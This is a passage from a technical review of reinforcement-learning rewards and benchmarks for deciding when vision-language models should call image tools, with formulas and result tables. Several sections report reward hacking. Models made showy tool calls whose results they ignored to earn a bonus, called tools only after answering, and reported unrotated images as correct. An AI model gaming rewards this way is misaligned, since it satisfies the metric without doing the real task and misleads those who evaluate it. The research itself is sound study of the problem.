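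The team set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$, $H = 0.3$ and $N = 1$, with eight rollouts per question. If one of the eight calls the tool, its bonus is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two do, each gets a bonus of 0.025, and if three do, the bonus is zero. Every call after the first carries a penalty of 0.05.

With this reward, the call rate fell for about 50 updates, stayed level for about 150 and then rose to 80% on the training questions. After training, Pixel Reasoner used its tools on 79% of V\* questions and 58% of questions in a counting test, so it was somewhat selective. Its accuracy on V\* was 84.3%, compared with 81.1% for the version trained without the bonus, which had stopped calling its tools.

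The same reward had a very different effect in *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026), which applied it to questions about three-dimensional space. The call rate approached 100% within 20 updates. The bonus can't directly explain a rate that high, because it vanishes above 30%. Questions with few calls may have kept pushing the rate up while no part of the reward pushed it down, since a single call carries no penalty.

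### Calls made for show

A bonus for calling can also teach a model to call the tool without using the result. When Su and colleagues left examples of recovering from a bad call out of the SFT stage, the model called the tool more and more often, its calls increasingly failed, and it ignored the results. In some rollouts, the tool returned an error message, but the model still received the bonus for the call and worked out the correct answer from the original input.

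In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a model trained with a tool reward but no penalties turned a rotated image upright, then kept calling orientation tools until it was no longer upright, and so got the question wrong. *CodeV* (2025) warns that rewarding individual calls encourages needless ones on tasks without visual search, such as some counting and captioning problems. On those tasks, it keeps the tool reward near zero and penalises only clear misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing.

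Helm and Gurevych trained one model with each bonus on the same data. The DeepEyes-style bonus, the stronger incentive, taught its model to aim the tool much better on the muffin-and-chihuahua grids. On 8×8 grids, the tool raised that model's accuracy from 67.3% to 88.5%, but raised the curiosity-bonus model's accuracy only from 66.8% to 69.3%. On single-cell grids, where there is nothing to look for, offering the tool lowered the first model's accuracy from 85.5% to 79.0% and raised the second's from 88.5% to 93.0%. On the four general benchmarks, the two models averaged 74.8% and 74.3% with the tool, only about 2 points above a model trained on the same questions without a tool.

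### Is collapse always a fault?

If a model stops calling the tool because it no longer needs it, little needs fixing. Kim and colleagues found a case that looks partly like this. They trained Mini-o3, which could already zoom, on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher or which way a person is facing. They tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions about photographs whose objects range widely in size, so zooming in only sometimes helps.

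With an outcome reward, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%, while the share of rollouts that used the tool fell from about 20% to about 2% by update 80. The team had already removed two possible biases against long, tool-using rollouts. It excluded rollouts that ran out of turns from the calculation instead of counting them as failures, and it used a version of the training objective that doesn't favour short responses. The call rate also fell, from about 40% to near zero, on a larger set of 6,000 questions.

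The team then trained the same model under other conditions:

| Training | Share of rollouts using the tool, start → end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Outcome reward, no tool allowed | 0% → 0% | 58.1% |
| DeepEyes-style bonus | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularization | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy regularization, no tool allowed | 0% → 0% | 57.8% |

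Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. During reinforcement learning it tends to fall, and the rollouts become alike. Entropy regularization counters this by adding a term to the objective:

$$J_{\mathrm{ent}} = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{\mathcal{H}}(\tau)], \qquad \lambda_t = 0.03 \cdot \max(0.9 - \mathcal{H}_t,\, 0)$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal{H}}(\tau)$ is the average entropy over the tokens of a rollout and $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the current entropy of the batch. The extra term acts only when entropy drops below 0.9. The team first tried a fixed weight, but a small one had no effect and a large one made the model mix languages and repeat itself endlessly.

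Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool works like scaffolding, helping a model learn until it can do without the tool. In their account, the benefit depends on how varied the early attempts are. Asked whether a man was facing a dressing room or a baby, the ordinary model repeatedly cropped his upper body, while the entropy-regularized one also inspected the stroller. The DeepEyes-style bonus led to about three times as many crops per question as the outcome reward did, but the crops overlapped just as much. With the entropy term applied for only the first 60 updates, the model still reached 62.5%.

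The best support for this account is the 5-point gap between entropy regularization with and without the tool. The 1.1-point gap under the outcome reward is much weaker evidence, because the answers were graded by another VLM, which disagreed with human checkers on 2 to 6% of a sample, depending on the training condition. Banning the tool may also have hurt performance in itself, since Mini-o3 had learned to use it.

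Other evidence is mixed. On VQA-RAD, a medical-image question set, Kim and colleagues found the same order with a different model and a wider range of tools: 46.3% with the outcome reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with entropy regularization. Helm and Gurevych found that versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained with the tool did slightly better without it than a model that had never had a tool. But for InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, every tool-trained model did worse than the tool-free one.

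Early tool use may help a model learn, but it can't restore pixels that software removes from a later image. Collapse to never calling the tool is therefore more clearly a fault in visual search, where the targets are tiny. Pixel Reasoner lost 3 points on V\* without its bonus. Ma and colleagues sampled wrong answers given without a tool call and judged that the model should have called the tool in most of them.

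### Teaching the tool before the task

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, saw both failures while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. With accuracy as the only reward, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image. When they added a DeepEyes-style bonus, the model called the tools more often, but in many rollouts it did so only after answering. This makes sense because the bonus requires a correct answer and a tool call but doesn't require the call to come first, so the model can earn it with a late call without affecting the answer.

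Their alternative, ToolsRL, splits training into two stages of 200 updates each. In the first, the model isn't rewarded for answering the original question. It receives a task such as finding every object that a question mentions and reporting which crop shows each one, and the reward depends on how well it used the tool. For zooming, the score compares the model's box with the known position of the object:

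$$\mathrm{ModF1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the part of the object inside the box, $FP$ the part of the box outside the object, and $FN$ the part of the object outside the box. A box that contains the object but is twice as wide and twice as high scores 0.87, while a box that covers only a quarter of the object scores 0.40. An ordinary F1 score, which gives $FP$ full weight, would be 0.40 for both. Accuracy on VisualProbe was 46.3% with the lower weight on $FP$, compared with 42.9% with equal weights. This fits Helm and Gurevych's finding that covering the target matters more than cropping it tightly.

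Rotating and flipping earn 1 if the image ends up the right way round and 0 if not. For a line or point drawn on a chart, the score is

$$s = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the correct place and $T$ a generous tolerance, a quarter of the image's width or height for a line. An earlier version gave credit only within 10 pixels, and the model hardly ever discovered how to draw.

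The tool reward in the first stage averages two scores. One is the best score that any step in the rollout achieves, which encourages the model to experiment. The other is the score of the image that the model names in its answer, which requires it to recognise a good result. With only the first score, the model made many redundant calls, and with only the second it made few. In the second stage, the model answers ordinary questions with all the tools available, and the reward depends only on accuracy and format. The model still made around 3 to 5 calls per question.

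The next table shows part of the team's comparison. The document test uses scanned pages, about 70% of them rotated or flipped, and gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Rotated documents | V\*, attributes | V\*, positions | VisualProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.6 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 41.9 |
| Accuracy and DeepEyes-style bonus | 71.1 | 92.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 |
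| Accuracy and supervised tool rewards, in one stage | 58.1 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 41.4 |
| ToolsRL, in two stages | 77.3 | 95.6 | 89.4 | 46.5 |

Supervised tool rewards helped only when training used them before the accuracy reward. When the two were combined in a single stage, the model often ended up reasoning in text alone. The gain from using tool rewards first was large on rotated documents, where the tool changes what the model can read, and small on V\*, where the model that mostly skipped tools did nearly as well.

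ToolsRL removes the main cause of early collapse, because the model can already use its tools when training starts to reward accuracy. But it does not teach the model when not to call them. The first stage had to exclude documents that were already upright, because when they were included, the model learned to report the original image as correct without rotating anything. The second stage does not penalize unnecessary calls, and on the visual-search benchmarks, where zooming alone should usually be enough, the model used several kinds of tool in 82% of cases.

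## How can one tell whether a question needed the tool?

The model that Dong and colleagues trained called its tools often, but neither a model's call rate nor its accuracy shows how many of its calls were needless. In *AdaptMMBench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered tools to eleven models on the same 1,300 questions. Among three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme each got 55.2% right and DeepEyesV2 got 54.9%. Yet Pixel Reasoner called a tool on 37% of the questions, Thyme on 3%, and DeepEyesV2 on all but one question.

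Models with nearly equal call rates can also differ in how well they choose when to call a tool. The 8-billion- and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL called a tool on 55% and 56% of the questions. The small model called one on 58% of the questions it got wrong without a tool and 52% of those it got right, so it was barely selective. For the large model, the figures were 76% and 47%.

Judging a tool call requires knowing how the model would have done without it, which varies from model to model. When Zhang and colleagues put their benchmark together, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could solve about 24% of the questions without tools. Fixed labels based on its results would have marked about three quarters of the benchmark as needing a tool. But GPT-5 answered 59% of the questions correctly without one, and Gemini 3 Pro 77%, so those labels would have penalised both models for correct direct answers.

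### Labels from each model's own answers

AdaptMMBench has 1,420 questions in five domains. There are 300 each about photographs, text-heavy images such as charts and documents, and screenshots of software. Another 200 are about science and 320 are about mathematics. The mathematics questions include 120 geometry problems that call for an extra line in the diagram, and the team scores these separately. The team also rotated some images or changed their brightness or contrast, so a model sometimes has to correct the image instead of zooming in.

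Each model takes the test in three ways. It answers tool-free, then with tools available, and then with the right evidence supplied, which means that it receives the original image together with the correct crop or the corrected picture. The tool-free result provides the label. If the model got the question wrong, the question counts as "tool-required" for that model, and if it got the question right, as "tool-redundant". Comparing these labels with the calls the model makes when tools are available gives a confusion matrix:

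| | Model calls a tool | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without a tool | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), underuse |
| Right without a tool | False positive (FP), overuse | True negative (TN) |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the four counts with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FN \cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

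It is 1 if the model calls exactly when the label requires it, 0 if its calls have no relation to the labels, and −1 if it always does the opposite. GPT-5 had 482 true positives, 392 false positives, 376 true negatives and 50 false negatives, so

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{482 \cdot 376 - 50 \cdot 392}{\sqrt{532 \cdot 768 \cdot 874 \cdot 426}} = \frac{161{,}632}{390{,}029} = 0.41$$

GPT-5 called a tool on 91% of the questions it had got wrong without one, but also on 51% of those it had got right. Gemini 3 Pro's counts were 284, 703, 296 and 17, which give 0.24. It missed even fewer of the questions that needed a tool, but made 703 needless calls. The table shows both call rates and accuracy, in per cent, for most of the models.

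| Model | Calls if wrong without tool | Calls if right without tool | MCC | Accuracy, tool-free → tool-available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 51% | 0.41 | 59.1 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 47% | 0.26 | 71.1 → 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 70% | 0.24 | 76.9 → 86.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85% | 73% | 0.14 | 68.5 → 71.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 42% | 31% | 0.11 | 48.5 → 55.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 52% | 0.06 | 56.3 → 61.5 |
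| DeepEyesV2 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 52.1 → 54.9 |
| Thyme | 3% | 3% | 0.01 | 51.9 → 55.2 |
| DeepEyes | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 49.2 → 53.1 |

DeepEyes always calls the tool, so it has no true negatives or false negatives, and the MCC formula becomes zero divided by zero. A small constant in the denominator makes the score 0. Thyme almost never calls the tool, and its call rate is nearly the same whether or not the question needs it, so its score is also close to 0. By this measure, both models fail to choose when to call, although DeepEyes makes 638 needless calls and Thyme misses 605 needed ones.

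Gemini 3 Pro is more accurate than GPT-5 but has a much lower MCC, partly because only 23% of the questions were labelled tool-required for Gemini, compared with 41% for GPT-5. When fewer questions need a tool, the same call rates produce a larger share of needless calls. If GPT-5 had kept its call rates for the two kinds of question but had Gemini's mix of labels, its MCC would have been 0.34. MCC scores are therefore not strictly comparable between models with very different tool-free accuracy.

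All eleven models date from 2025, and the top three on the *AdaptMMBench* website's leaderboard are still GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Pro. These scores therefore don't indicate how well the strongest models of late 2026 choose when to call a tool.

### Needing a tool and benefiting from one

A model that fails without tools needs help, but the tool may not be able to provide it. With the right evidence supplied, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 88.7%, a net increase of 385 correct answers, while 532 questions were tool-required. DeepEyes had a net increase of 215 with 662 tool-required questions, so even a perfect crop or correction would probably have left it with a wrong answer on most of those 662. MCC still counts a call on such a question as a good decision. DeepEyes also has no tool for rotating an image or changing its contrast, which some questions require.

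Better decisions about whether to call a tool could have fixed about 42 of the 277 questions GPT-5 got wrong with tools available, or 3 percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute 8.3% of the errors to needless calls. In one case, GPT-5 could count the icons in a screenshot by looking, but instead wrote code to detect their edges and got the wrong number. Most of its 392 needless calls added time without causing an error. In another 7.0% of the errors, GPT-5 had answered directly, and forcing it to use a tool corrected the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute 42.3% of the errors to looking in the wrong place or applying the wrong transformation, and 28.8% to questions beyond the model's ability.

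AdaptMMBench also measures what happens after the decision to call. GPT-5 judges a call valid if it runs without error and suits the reasoning before it. 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were valid, compared with 51% of DeepEyes's. Qwen3-VL-8B could thus use its tools competently, although its MCC was only 0.06. Another score is the share of solution steps, from a human-checked list, that the model completes before it first misses one. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B found the pause button on an audio player but took it to mean that the audio was paused, when it means that the audio is playing. The model had completed three of five steps.

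### Lucky guesses and unlucky failures

Zhang and colleagues label each question based on a single tool-free answer. If a question has four options, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting it labeled "tool-redundant". The opposite error occurs when a model that usually answers correctly fails on that one attempt.

Thyme's results contain some of these errors. Offering tools raised its score by 42 questions, but it called a tool on only 20 of the questions it had previously got wrong, so at least 22 questions must have changed from wrong to right without a call. Zhang and colleagues report that direct answers with and without tools available differed on only 2% of samples. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences on questions that a model had answered correctly without tools and answered directly again when tools were available. On average over five benchmarks,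 Thyme got 19% of these wrong the second time, and CodeV, another model that edits images with code, got 29% wrong.

Such errors limit the score any model can reach. If half the questions truly needed a tool and one label in ten was wrong, equally often in both directions, a model that chose perfectly would have an MCC of 0.8.

Repeating the tool-free test helps, but it requires a threshold for how many correct answers are enough. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question ten times and counted the tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were right. Wang and colleagues ran each question five times and required at least four right answers. The table shows how often each rule would class a question as not needing a tool, given the model's chance of answering it correctly.

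| Chance of a correct tool-free answer | One run, correct | Ten runs, all correct | Five runs, at least four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 92% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

The ten-run rule removes lucky guesses almost entirely, but it usually classes a question as needing a tool even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten. That may be sensible where errors are serious. The result also depends on the number of runs, because with enough of them the rule would class every question that a model can ever get wrong as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues increased the runs from 5 to 10 and then 15, the share of arithmetic problems classed as needing a tool rose from 26% to 32% and then 35%, averaged over four models.

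### Ten runs on text models

Cheng and colleagues tested four language models on tasks without images. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table gives overuse and underuse as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Arithmetic, overuse | Arithmetic, underuse | TruthfulQA, overuse | TruthfulQA, underuse |
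|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Overuse and underuse together total 26.5% to 54.0% on arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA. Which error a model makes can depend on the tool. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator and underused search, while Qwen3-4B did the opposite.

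The total alone can mislead. Qwen3-4B had the lowest total on arithmetic, 26.5%, but it needed the calculator for only 20.9% of the problems, so its total would have been even lower without any calls. MCC doesn't reward never calling, which scores 0. Calculated from the published counts, Qwen3-4B's MCC on arithmetic is 0.16, below Qwen3-8B's 0.22, even though Qwen3-8B had a higher total, 41.7%. Llama-3.2-3B scores −0.07 because it called the calculator on a smaller share of the problems it needed help with (25%) than of those it could reliably solve alone (31%).

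Cheng and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the ten-run label before the model answers, using the model's internal activations as it reads the question. They then forced a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocked calls otherwise. On questions the probe hadn't seen, the combined rate of overuse and underuse for Qwen3-8B fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 37.8% to 14.8% on arithmetic and from 28.7% to 15.9% on TruthfulQA.

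The team concludes that models often recognise their limits but fail to act on them. The probe's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The researchers trained the probe on the labels but did not train the models on them, so we would expect the probe to match the labels better. The probe could also use the length of an arithmetic problem, which partly indicates its difficulty. Still, the probe is a better guide than the models' own answers. When the team asked the models whether they needed a tool, the MCC of their replies on arithmetic was between 0.07 and 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B said it did not need one for any question in TruthfulQA. Asking also changed the models' behaviour. After being asked, Qwen3-8B changed its decision about whether to call a tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

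### Beacon's measures of choice and effect

Wang and colleagues applied repeated sampling to images. They call a question "text-easy" for a model if at least four of its five tool-free answers are correct and "text-hard" if at most one is. They leave out questions with two or three correct answers. The model then answers each question five more times with tools available. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of easy questions and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of hard ones, and let $u_x$ be the share of these five new answers to question $x$ that include a call. "Mode Adaptiveness" (MA) has two parts:

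$$MA_{\mathrm{text}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}} u_x}{|\mathcal{E}|}, \qquad MA_{\mathrm{tool}} = \frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} u_x}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

$MA_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the share of easy questions the model answers without calling the tool, and $MA_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is the share of hard questions it answers with a call. Their mean is 50% for a model that always calls, never calls or calls at random. Unlike MCC, this mean doesn't depend on how many questions are hard.

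Two further measures concern the effect of the calls. Of the five answers to question $x$ with tools available, let $g_x$ be the number that include a call and are correct, and $h_x$ the number that include a call and are wrong. With $N$ the number of all questions,

$$\text{Tool-Gain} = \frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} g_x}{5N}, \qquad \text{Tool-Harm} = \frac{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}} h_x}{5N}$$

The results below are percentages averaged over HR-Bench 4K and four tests of perception, mathematics and tool use. Metis and Beacon both start from Qwen3-VL-8B.

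| Model | $MA_{\mathrm{tool}}$ | $MA_{\mathrm{text}}$ | Mean | Tool-Gain | Tool-Harm | Accuracy, tool-free → tool-available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 4.3 | 93.0 | 48.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 46.9 → 47.6 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 99.7 | 0.6 | 50.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 44.9 → 45.7 |
| CodeV | 14.8 | 77.5 | 46.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 46.9 → 47.2 |
| Metis | 32.6 | 72.7 | 52.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 52.7 → 52.2 |
| Beacon | 94.8 | 22.9 | 58.8 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 51.6 → 53.5 |

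Beacon was the most selective of the five, but it still called a tool in 77% of its answers to easy questions. It did best on HR-Bench 4K, where it called a tool in 97% of its answers to hard questions and 63% of its answers to easy ones.

When a model's tool use is judged against its own tool-free answers, poor tool-free answers can make the tool look useful. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual perception, DeepEyesV2 got 1.4% right without tools and 11.4% with them, and its Tool-Gain exceeded its Tool-Harm by 10.1 points. The other four models got between 12% and 16% right without tools, so DeepEyesV2 had probably lost the ability to answer properly without them. Excluding BabyVision lowers DeepEyesV2's average margin of gain over harm from +1.7 to −0.4.

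To compare models more fairly, Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by how the original Qwen3-VL-8B did on them. On four of the benchmarks, gain exceeded harm by 2.2 points for Beacon and 0.8 for Metis. They did not recalculate Mode Adaptiveness with this fixed split, because the original model's failures don't show what a further-trained model needs.

### Estimating need during training

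Beacon's training uses the model's own success rate as well. The model can write Python code to crop, rotate or draw on an image and to calculate. Its SFT data combine about 15,000 solutions with code, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for questions that Qwen3-VL-8B mostly failed, with 30,000 correct direct answers by Qwen3-VL-8B itself. During reinforcement learning, the eight rollouts on each question double as a test of need:

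$$R_{\mathrm{adaptive}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct direct answer} \\ 0.25 & \text{correct with code, if any direct answer in the group is correct} \\ 1 & \text{correct with code, if no direct answer in the group is correct} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

The full reward is 0.9 times this value plus 0.1 for correct format.

If three of eight rollouts use code and are right, while the other five answer directly and are wrong, each rollout with code has an advantage of +1.29. If one of the direct answers happens to be right, its advantage is +2.46, and that of each rollout with code falls to +0.10. A single lucky guess therefore removes most of the reinforcement for calling the tool, but not all of it, because correct rollouts with code still receive a reward of 0.25. When a group contains a correct direct answer, using code still gets a higher average reward if it succeeds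 more than four times as often as answering directly.

In an earlier version of the reward, Wang and colleagues had the model produce an additional group of direct answers for each question and treated code as unnecessary if any direct answer in either group was right. Code use collapsed, and performance fell sharply on V\* and HR-Bench. If a direct answer has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 8 attempts succeeds 57% of the time, and at least one of 16 succeeds 81% of the time, so the extra attempts made more questions look easy. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, where a single failure is decisive, extra attempts have the opposite effect. Neither rule estimates the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt, which is what matters when it has to decide whether to use the tool.

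If all eight rollouts fail, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the question with code and writes a hint that doesn't contain the answer. Beacon tries again with the hint, and training reinforces the successful attempts as if there had been no hint. This recovered a usable training signal for about 40% of the groups of eight failed rollouts.

The reward made Beacon somewhat more selective. Mean Mode Adaptiveness was 56.2% after SFT, 56.3% after further training with ordinary GRPO and 59.7% with the adaptive reward. Adding the hints lowered Mode Adaptiveness to 58.8% but raised average accuracy over 13 benchmarks from 57.8% to 59.0%.

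### When one model's need stands in for another's

Identifying one set of questions that need a tool and using it for every model takes less work than testing each model separately. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for part of the benchmark in *OpenVisTool*. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus questions about charts and tables, five times with tools and five times without. They kept a question if tools raised at least one model's success rate by 0.4, or two more correct answers out of five. This left 110 of 2,162 chart questions and 126 of 5,522 table questions. The other 323 questions in OpenVisTool-Bench, which they didn't filter by the effect of tools, cover visual search, locating items on a screen and rebuilding web pages.

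This method selects questions on which tools improve the results, whereas AdaptMMBench's label is based only on failure without a tool. Some questions can still pass by luck. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly with or without tools, it will get two more correct answers with tools than without them 17% of the time. At least one of three such models will do so 43% of the time if their results are independent. Few questions can be this uncertain for all three models, because otherwise more would have passed. Still, the gains measured on the selected questions will tend to be too high, so a fair test needs new runs.

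In new runs with other models, the benefit varied widely. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the selected questions.

| Model | Charts, tool-free → tool-available | Tables, tool-free → tool-available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3 → 66.6 | 48.9 → 53.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.9 → 64.3 | 34.4 → 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.7 → 47.7 | 29.8 → 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.6 → 28.4 | 29.0 → 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.1 → 20.9 | 26.7 → 24.6 |

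GPT-5.5 answered most of the chart questions correctly without tools, although tools had helped at least one strong model on each of them. Qwen3.5-9B failed most of the questions without tools, so by AdaptMMBench's rule it needed a tool more often than GPT-5.5 did. But it did worse with tools, because it couldn't use them well. After training on OpenVisTool-42K, a set of about 42,000 example solutions, it scored 49.3% on charts and 43.1% on tables with tools available. Whether a model benefits from a tool can therefore change with training, even on the same questions.

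Xiang and colleagues built OpenVisTool-42K by testing when a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, needed tools. They kept questions that it got right in at most two of four runs without tools, and had the stronger Qwen3.5-Plus solve them with tools. They then gave Qwen3.5-9B the tool calls and results, but not the stronger model's reasoning or answer, and kept a solution only if Qwen3.5-9B got at least one more correct answer in four runs than it had without tools. The calls can include code or labelled boxes, so they may still pass on some of the stronger model's reasoning.

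Filtering for both a correct answer and a useful set of calls gave an average of 45.8% on OpenVisTool-Bench, 1.7 points more than filtering for correctness alone. The data also helped models whose need for tools nobody had measured. With tools available, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 43.8% to 49.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 23.3% to 32.9%. Measurements of one model's need for tools can be good enough for choosing examples of how to use them. They are a poor basis for teaching other models when not to call a tool, and OpenVisTool-42K has no examples of that because every solution in it includes at least one call.

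## Can a model be rewarded for calling the tool only on questions where it helps?

A DeepEyes-style bonus rewards any tool call that precedes a correct answer, even if the model didn't need the call. One remedy is to base the bonus on the tool's measured benefit, $\Delta S$, the model's accuracy on a question with the tool minus its accuracy on the same question without it. The model then receives a bonus for calling the tool where $\Delta S$ is positive and, in some designs, a penalty where it is negative.

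An outcome reward already favours tool calls on questions where they make the model being trained more accurate. A separate bonus is useful when that signal is missing or misleading because calling the tool and answering directly work equally well, the model still uses the tool badly, or it always makes the same choice. How well the bonus works in these cases depends on which model's success with and without the tool it compares, and on when it makes the comparison.

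### A larger model's success, measured once

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTooler-V*, measured the benefit with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which attempted each training question eight times with tools and eight times without. They call the difference the Tool Benefit Score. The learner was the 7-billion-parameter version, with tools for cropping images, extracting frames or clips from videos and drawing a path between two points. Their training method, AT-GRPO, uses the score in an extra reward:

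$$R^t = \Delta S \cdot \exp\left(-\gamma\left(\frac{n - n_{\max}}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right), \qquad R = R^o + 0.6\,R^t$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls in the rollout, $n_{\max}$ is the most that the model may make, $\gamma$ is 2, and $R^o$ is the usual reward for correctness and format. With an illustrative maximum of four calls, $R^t$ takes these values:

| Calls | Benefit +0.5 | Benefit −0.5 |
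|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| 1 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

A direct answer also gets a small reward term, but only differences in reward between rollouts matter in GRPO. With the weight of 0.6 applied, one call on a question with a benefit of −0.5 lowers the reward by about 0.06 compared with a direct answer, and four calls lower it by 0.26.

On helpful questions, the reward grows with every call. A correct answer after four calls receives 0.20 more than a correct answer after one, even if the first crop already showed everything needed. The team intended this growth, but the benefit score doesn't justify it, because it compares runs with tools to runs without them, not many calls to few. The extra reward for four calls is also the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

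Eight runs each way give only a rough estimate. If the 72-billion-parameter model is right half the time with or without tools, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{8} + \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{8}} = 0.25$$

Calling the tool has no true benefit on such a question, yet the question's score comes out positive 40% of the time and negative another 40%. Even a small error can matter if it changes the sign. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct, and some make one call while the rest make none. The extra reward is then the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size, as it did with the DeepEyes-style bonus. A score of −0.125, a difference of one success in eight, therefore discourages calling as strongly as a score of −0.5. Because the score is fixed, a question with the wrong sign trains the model in the wrong direction whenever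 it comes up.

The score also describes the larger model rather than the one being trained. The larger model may read small text that the learner can't, so the score discourages calls that the learner needs. It may also aim its crops better, so the score shows a benefit that the learner can't yet get. That can be useful early on, because training on its own badly aimed crops would otherwise lead the learner to stop calling the tool.

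On V\*, the learner scored 87.0% with SFT and plain GRPO, and 89.8% with SFT and AT-GRPO, a difference of about five questions. The average over four benchmarks, two of them with videos, rose from 67.6% to 69.9%. A model trained on the same questions without tools scored 84.4% on V\*, 5.4 points below the AT-GRPO model, but it apparently had no SFT, so tools may not explain the whole gap. The matching model with tools, trained by plain GRPO without SFT, scored 85.1%, only 0.7 points higher than the model without tools.

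There is little direct evidence that the model became selective. The main results don't include how often it called the tool. They show that responses got much shorter early in training, which could be due to fewer calls or shorter reasoning.

### The learner's own success, measured before reinforcement learning

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) took the measurements in *ToolVision* from the model they were about to train, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that had just completed supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model's tools include separate programs for reading text, finding objects from a description, estimating depth and counting, as well as ordinary operations such as cropping and rotating.

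A model that has only learned to imitate tool use can't show a benefit from it, so the SFT examples had to suit the model's abilities. For questions the original model failed, a stronger model proposed tool steps and ran them. After each step, eight models, some no larger than the learner, tried to answer the question from the evidence so far. The team abandoned a sequence of steps if the eight models' score fell, or if it didn't rise for two steps in a row.

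The team also trained a model on the stronger model's successful solutions without this filter. That lowered accuracy on V\* from 77.5% to 59.7%, while the filtered examples left it at 77.0%. The model trained on unfiltered solutions had learned to write crop coordinates without being able to see where the target was. It cropped on 54 to 74% of questions in the three high-resolution benchmarks, compared with 35 to 41% for the model trained on filtered solutions, which often used the object finder to place its crops. After the same reinforcement learning, the two models scored 83.8% and 85.9% on V\*, respectively.

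To measure the benefit, the team had the SFT model answer each candidate question 16 times without tools. If at most eight answers were correct, the model tried eight more times with tools available, and could call them or not. The results sorted the questions into three groups:

| Group | Correct without tools (of 16) | With tools available (8 tries) | Weight $w$ | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
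| Strong | 0–8 | At least 2 correct with a call, at most 1 correct without | 0.5 | 8,460 |
| Weak | 0–8 | Exactly 1 correct with a call | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| Ordinary | 9–15 | Not tested | 0 | 9,980 |

The team left out questions that the model always solved without tools and hard questions on which tools brought no clear benefit. The reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{proto}} + w\,R_{\mathrm{mut}} - 0.05\max(0,\ n - 6)$$

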